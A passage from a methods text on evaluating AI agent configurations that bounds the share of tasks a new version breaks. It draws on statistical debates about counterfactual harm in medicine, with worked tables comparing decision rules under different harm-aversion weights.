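5. Choose the terms of the bounds, the assumptions to try and the range of any sensitivity parameter.
6. Publish a digital fingerprint of the plan. Agarwal and Jain did this for their task set, randomised schedule and the source code of every condition in their main experiment.

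For each run, the evaluator should record the configuration that actually ran, the starting state, the agent's memory, the position of each random-number generator and the other runs in progress. The log should include crashed and abandoned runs too. Later replay checks depend on these records.

The average difference is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 8.1. The table then gives bounds on negative flips, starting with the fewest assumptions, and each row adds to the assumptions above it. The last column also accounts for sampling error, using 95% intervals for the true share.

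| What the row adds | Negative flips, unlimited data | Negative flips, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, an accurate log and no interference | 0% to 15% | 0% to 17.6% |
| Task type, recorded before the run | 2% to 6% | 0.2% to 7.7% |
| Success under A does not make success under B less likely within a type | 2% to 5% | 0.2% to 6.5% |
| The correlation within each type is between 0.1 and 0.3 | 3.3% to 4.4% | 1.9% to 5.9% |

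The second row should be the main result because it needs no new assumption about how the outcomes pair up. The next two rows do need such assumptions, and the report should state the reason for them, such as paired runs of similar tasks in a sandbox. If the evaluator can replay some of the live tasks, a separate row should give the combined range and the allowance for replay error.

The report should also list assumptions that the data contradict. Here, "B never does worse" implies a negative flip rate of 0%, which is just outside the interval in the second row. The evidence against this assumption is weak, so the evaluator should print the gap on easy tasks and its standard error beside it.

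## Whether unobservable per-input harm should decide between configurations

An operator who follows this protocol might learn that B succeeds on 5% more tasks than A overall, and that between 2% and 6% of all tasks would succeed under A but fail under B. Statisticians disagree about whether those failures should affect the choice between A and B. They mostly debate the question in medicine, where a doctor could count the patients a treatment harms or look only at how many recover.

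Per-input harm can affect the choice between configurations only if harm weighs more than benefit. The rate of improvements minus the rate of negative flips always equals the difference in success rates, so an operator who weighs them equally will choose by success rates alone. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) makes the same point about pass-or-fail outcomes in general.

### Equal recovery rates, unequal harm

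Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it.

| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment cures them | 60% | 80% |
| Treatment does nothing | 40%, half of whom recover anyway | 0% |
| Treatment kills them | 0% | 20% |
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

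According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. The 10% harm rate for treatment 2 rests on the assumption that the fatal reaction is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated. The survival rates alone are consistent with either treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients, so a trial could not distinguish the treatments.

Their definition of harm compares the outcome of the chosen action with the outcome of a *default action*. Averaged over outcomes, it is

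harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(chosen))]

where U is the value of the outcome to the person affected. Gains for some people do not cancel losses for others. To weigh harm against results, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected value, and call λ the *harm aversion*. If a success is worth 1 and A is the default, the harm of choosing B is the share of negative flips, N, and B comes out ahead when

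b − a > λN

At λ = 1, a task that B breaks counts as two lost successes.

How much harm a switch causes depends heavily on which action is the default. The default might be no treatment when assessing a drug, or the standard treatment when judging whether a doctor was negligent. An operator now running A would probably take A as the default. If the operator had already switched to B, staying with B would by definition cause no harm, and going back to A would harm the 5% to 20% of tasks that only B completes. With a large enough λ, an operator might therefore keep A if they started with it, but would never go back to A if they started with B.

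In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues find that lowering the dose from the most effective level can reduce the harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. But the calculation assumes that one hidden number determines each patient's response at every dose, an assumption much like the rank preservation discussed earlier.

### A drug that kills 21% of men

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that data on people's own choices can reveal harm that a trial misses. Their invented drug treats a deadly disease, and a randomized trial finds the same survival rates for men and women. A survey then records what happens when people decide for themselves. These are the figures for men:

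| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the trial | 49% | 21% |
| Share of men who choose this | 70% | 30% |
| Survival among those who choose it | 70% | 70% |

The trial alone allows the drug to kill between 0% and 21% of men. The survey settles the figure:

1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men.
2. If every man took the drug, 49% would survive. The men who choose it already account for all of these survivors, so every man who avoids it would die if he took it.
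3. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men. The drug would kill exactly these men.

By the same reasoning, the drug saves 49% of men. For women, different survey results imply that it saves 28% and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a real decision.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the exact figure comes from a hidden determinism, in which every man who avoids the drug would certainly die if he took it and every man who chooses it would certainly die without it. The example's trial and survey data are also barely consistent. If only 48% of treated men had survived the trial, its results would have contradicted the survey's.

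Sarvet and Stensrud mainly object that this harm can be found without comparing each man's outcome with the drug to his outcome without it. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and lowers it by 70 among men who would not. If a doctor asks each man what he would choose and follows his answer, 70% of the men survive. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever a trial combined with data on free choices establishes that a treatment harms someone, the treatment is also harmful on average among either the people who would choose it or those who would not.

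That result covers only harm that the data prove. In the running example without task features, neither approach detects any harm, yet B could still break 15% of tasks.

The trial and the survey must also describe the same population, which Dawid and Senn consider very unlikely in practice (*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, 2023). They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs whose two parts had nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes for the same drug differed between the parts.

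### What acting on harm can cost

Dawid and Senn call the use of counterfactual harm in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". They use Mueller and Pearl's figures for men to show what could go wrong:

1. Of every 100 men, 49 survive if all take the drug and 21 survive if none do.
2. The drug saves 49 men and kills 21. The other 30 die either way.
3. The doctor does not know which men are which, or what each would have chosen.
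4. A man the drug kills counts three times as much as a man it saves (λ = 2).
5. Since 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63, the doctor withholds the drug.

As a result, 21 men survive rather than 49. Instead of this rule, Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men at risk. Finding one would make premise 3 false and raise survival to 70%. A defender of counting harm could also choose a smaller weight, since the rule withholds the drug only if a death the drug causes counts more than 2.33 times as much as a life it saves.

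But a smaller weight does not remove the problem. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023), which says it is not promoting either approach, notes that a policy that penalises counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than the policy that maximises survival. It adds that patients almost never learn whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check by observation whether the policy achieved its aim.

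In another of Mueller and Pearl's examples, the death rate in a trial is 10% both with and without a drug that also relieves pain. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl expect patients with mild pain to refuse it in the second case. Yet a patient who does not know how the drug would affect their survival has a 10% chance of dying whether or not they take it, so refusing it gives up the pain relief without reducing the risk. It is hard to see how knowing the share of patients killed by the drug would help someone choosing for themselves.

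Counting harm makes more sense when one party decides for others who rely on the current arrangement. A customer whose weekly report has always worked under A may be angrier about a failure than a customer whose report never worked. However, an operator can observe many of these effects, since the log records earlier successes and a test that randomizes customers can measure complaints, repeated work and cancellations. The operator can include these effects in the outcome and compare averages as usual, and needs the counterfactual only for effects that leave no trace.

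### When most tasks get worse after two upgrades

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which appears with more than two options and more than two possible outcomes. They compare three invented approaches to tuberculosis, ranking outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Approach | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
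| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. A doctor who switches to any treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms would end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment. An AI team that used the same rule to release each version could likewise find, after two updates, that most tasks score lower than at the start.

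This happens because the rule depends only on how many people get worse, not on how much worse they get. Richens and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by measuring the size of each loss. On a fixed scale, an input's loss from A to a third version C cannot exceed its loss from A to B plus its loss from B to C. If both steps pass the test for a given λ, so does the direct switch from A to C. With pass-or-fail outcomes, every loss has the same size, so counting negative flips also avoids the problem.

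### Choosing with only a range

Dawid and Senn also object that the share harmed is almost never known exactly. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, answer that a decision may not need an exact figure. The new option passes the test if the upper bound on this share is below the average gain divided by λ. In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, the gain is 28 points and the treatment harms between 0% and 12% of patients. At λ = 2 the limit is 14%, so the test favours treatment whatever the true share is. Watson and Beckers leave the ethical objection aside.

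They also show that a weaker form of monotonicity can settle some decisions. It assumes that treatment does not lower any patient's probability of recovery, though chance can still make an individual result worse. In their example, this lowers the upper bound on harm from 16% to 11.5%, which is enough to justify treatment at λ = 2. In the running example, it would lower the upper bound on negative flips only from 15% to 12.6%. Under this assumption, all of those flips would be due to chance, and an operator may not want to penalise them. Watson and Beckers suggest setting λ based on the harm that an ineffective treatment would appear to cause by chance alone.

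When the range does not settle the matter, the operator needs a further rule. Three common ones are:

- **Expected outcome.** Choose the configuration with the higher success rate and ignore flips.
- **Worst case.** Assume the highest share of negative flips in the range, and choose B only if it still comes out ahead.
- **Minimax regret.** For each choice, work out the most it could lose compared with the other choice, then pick the one with the smaller maximum loss.

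In 1,000 tasks, B succeeds at 50 more than A. It fails at between 0 and 150 tasks that A would have completed, or between 20 and 60 once the evaluator knows the task type. The table shows B's advantage over A, measured in successes, for several values of λ, and leaves out sampling error.

| Extra cost per negative flip (λ) | B's advantage, success rates only | Worst case | Minimax regret | B's advantage, with task type | Worst case | Minimax regret |
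|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5 to 50 | B | B | 35 to 45 | B | B |
| 0.5 | −25 to 50 | A | B | 20 to 40 | B | B |
| 1 | −100 to 50 | A | A | −10 to 30 | A | B |
| 3 | −400 to 50 | A | A | −130 to −10 | A | A |

The expected-outcome rule chooses B in every row. At λ = 1 with success rates only, choosing B could lose 100 units and keeping A could lose 50, so minimax regret keeps A. With task type, choosing B could lose 10 and keeping A could lose 30, so minimax regret switches to B. For two options, minimax regret is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range for negative flips. An operator who averages over the range, treating every value as equally likely, would make the same choice.

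Without task type, the worst-case rule selects A instead of B once λ exceeds 0.33, and the minimax-regret rule does once λ exceeds 0.67. With task type, these thresholds rise to 0.83 and 1.25. When λ is above 2.5, A is better for every value in the range. Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing among such rules adds a subjective decision that comparing averages does not require. More data of the same kind would not make the rules agree.

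The split described earlier, which uses A for easy tasks and B for hard ones, avoids most of this conflict if the small gap on easy tasks is real. In 1,000 tasks, it has 70 more successes than A and breaks at most 20 tasks. Even at λ = 3, its advantage over A is between 10 and 70 units, so the split is better than A under all three rules for every λ in the table.
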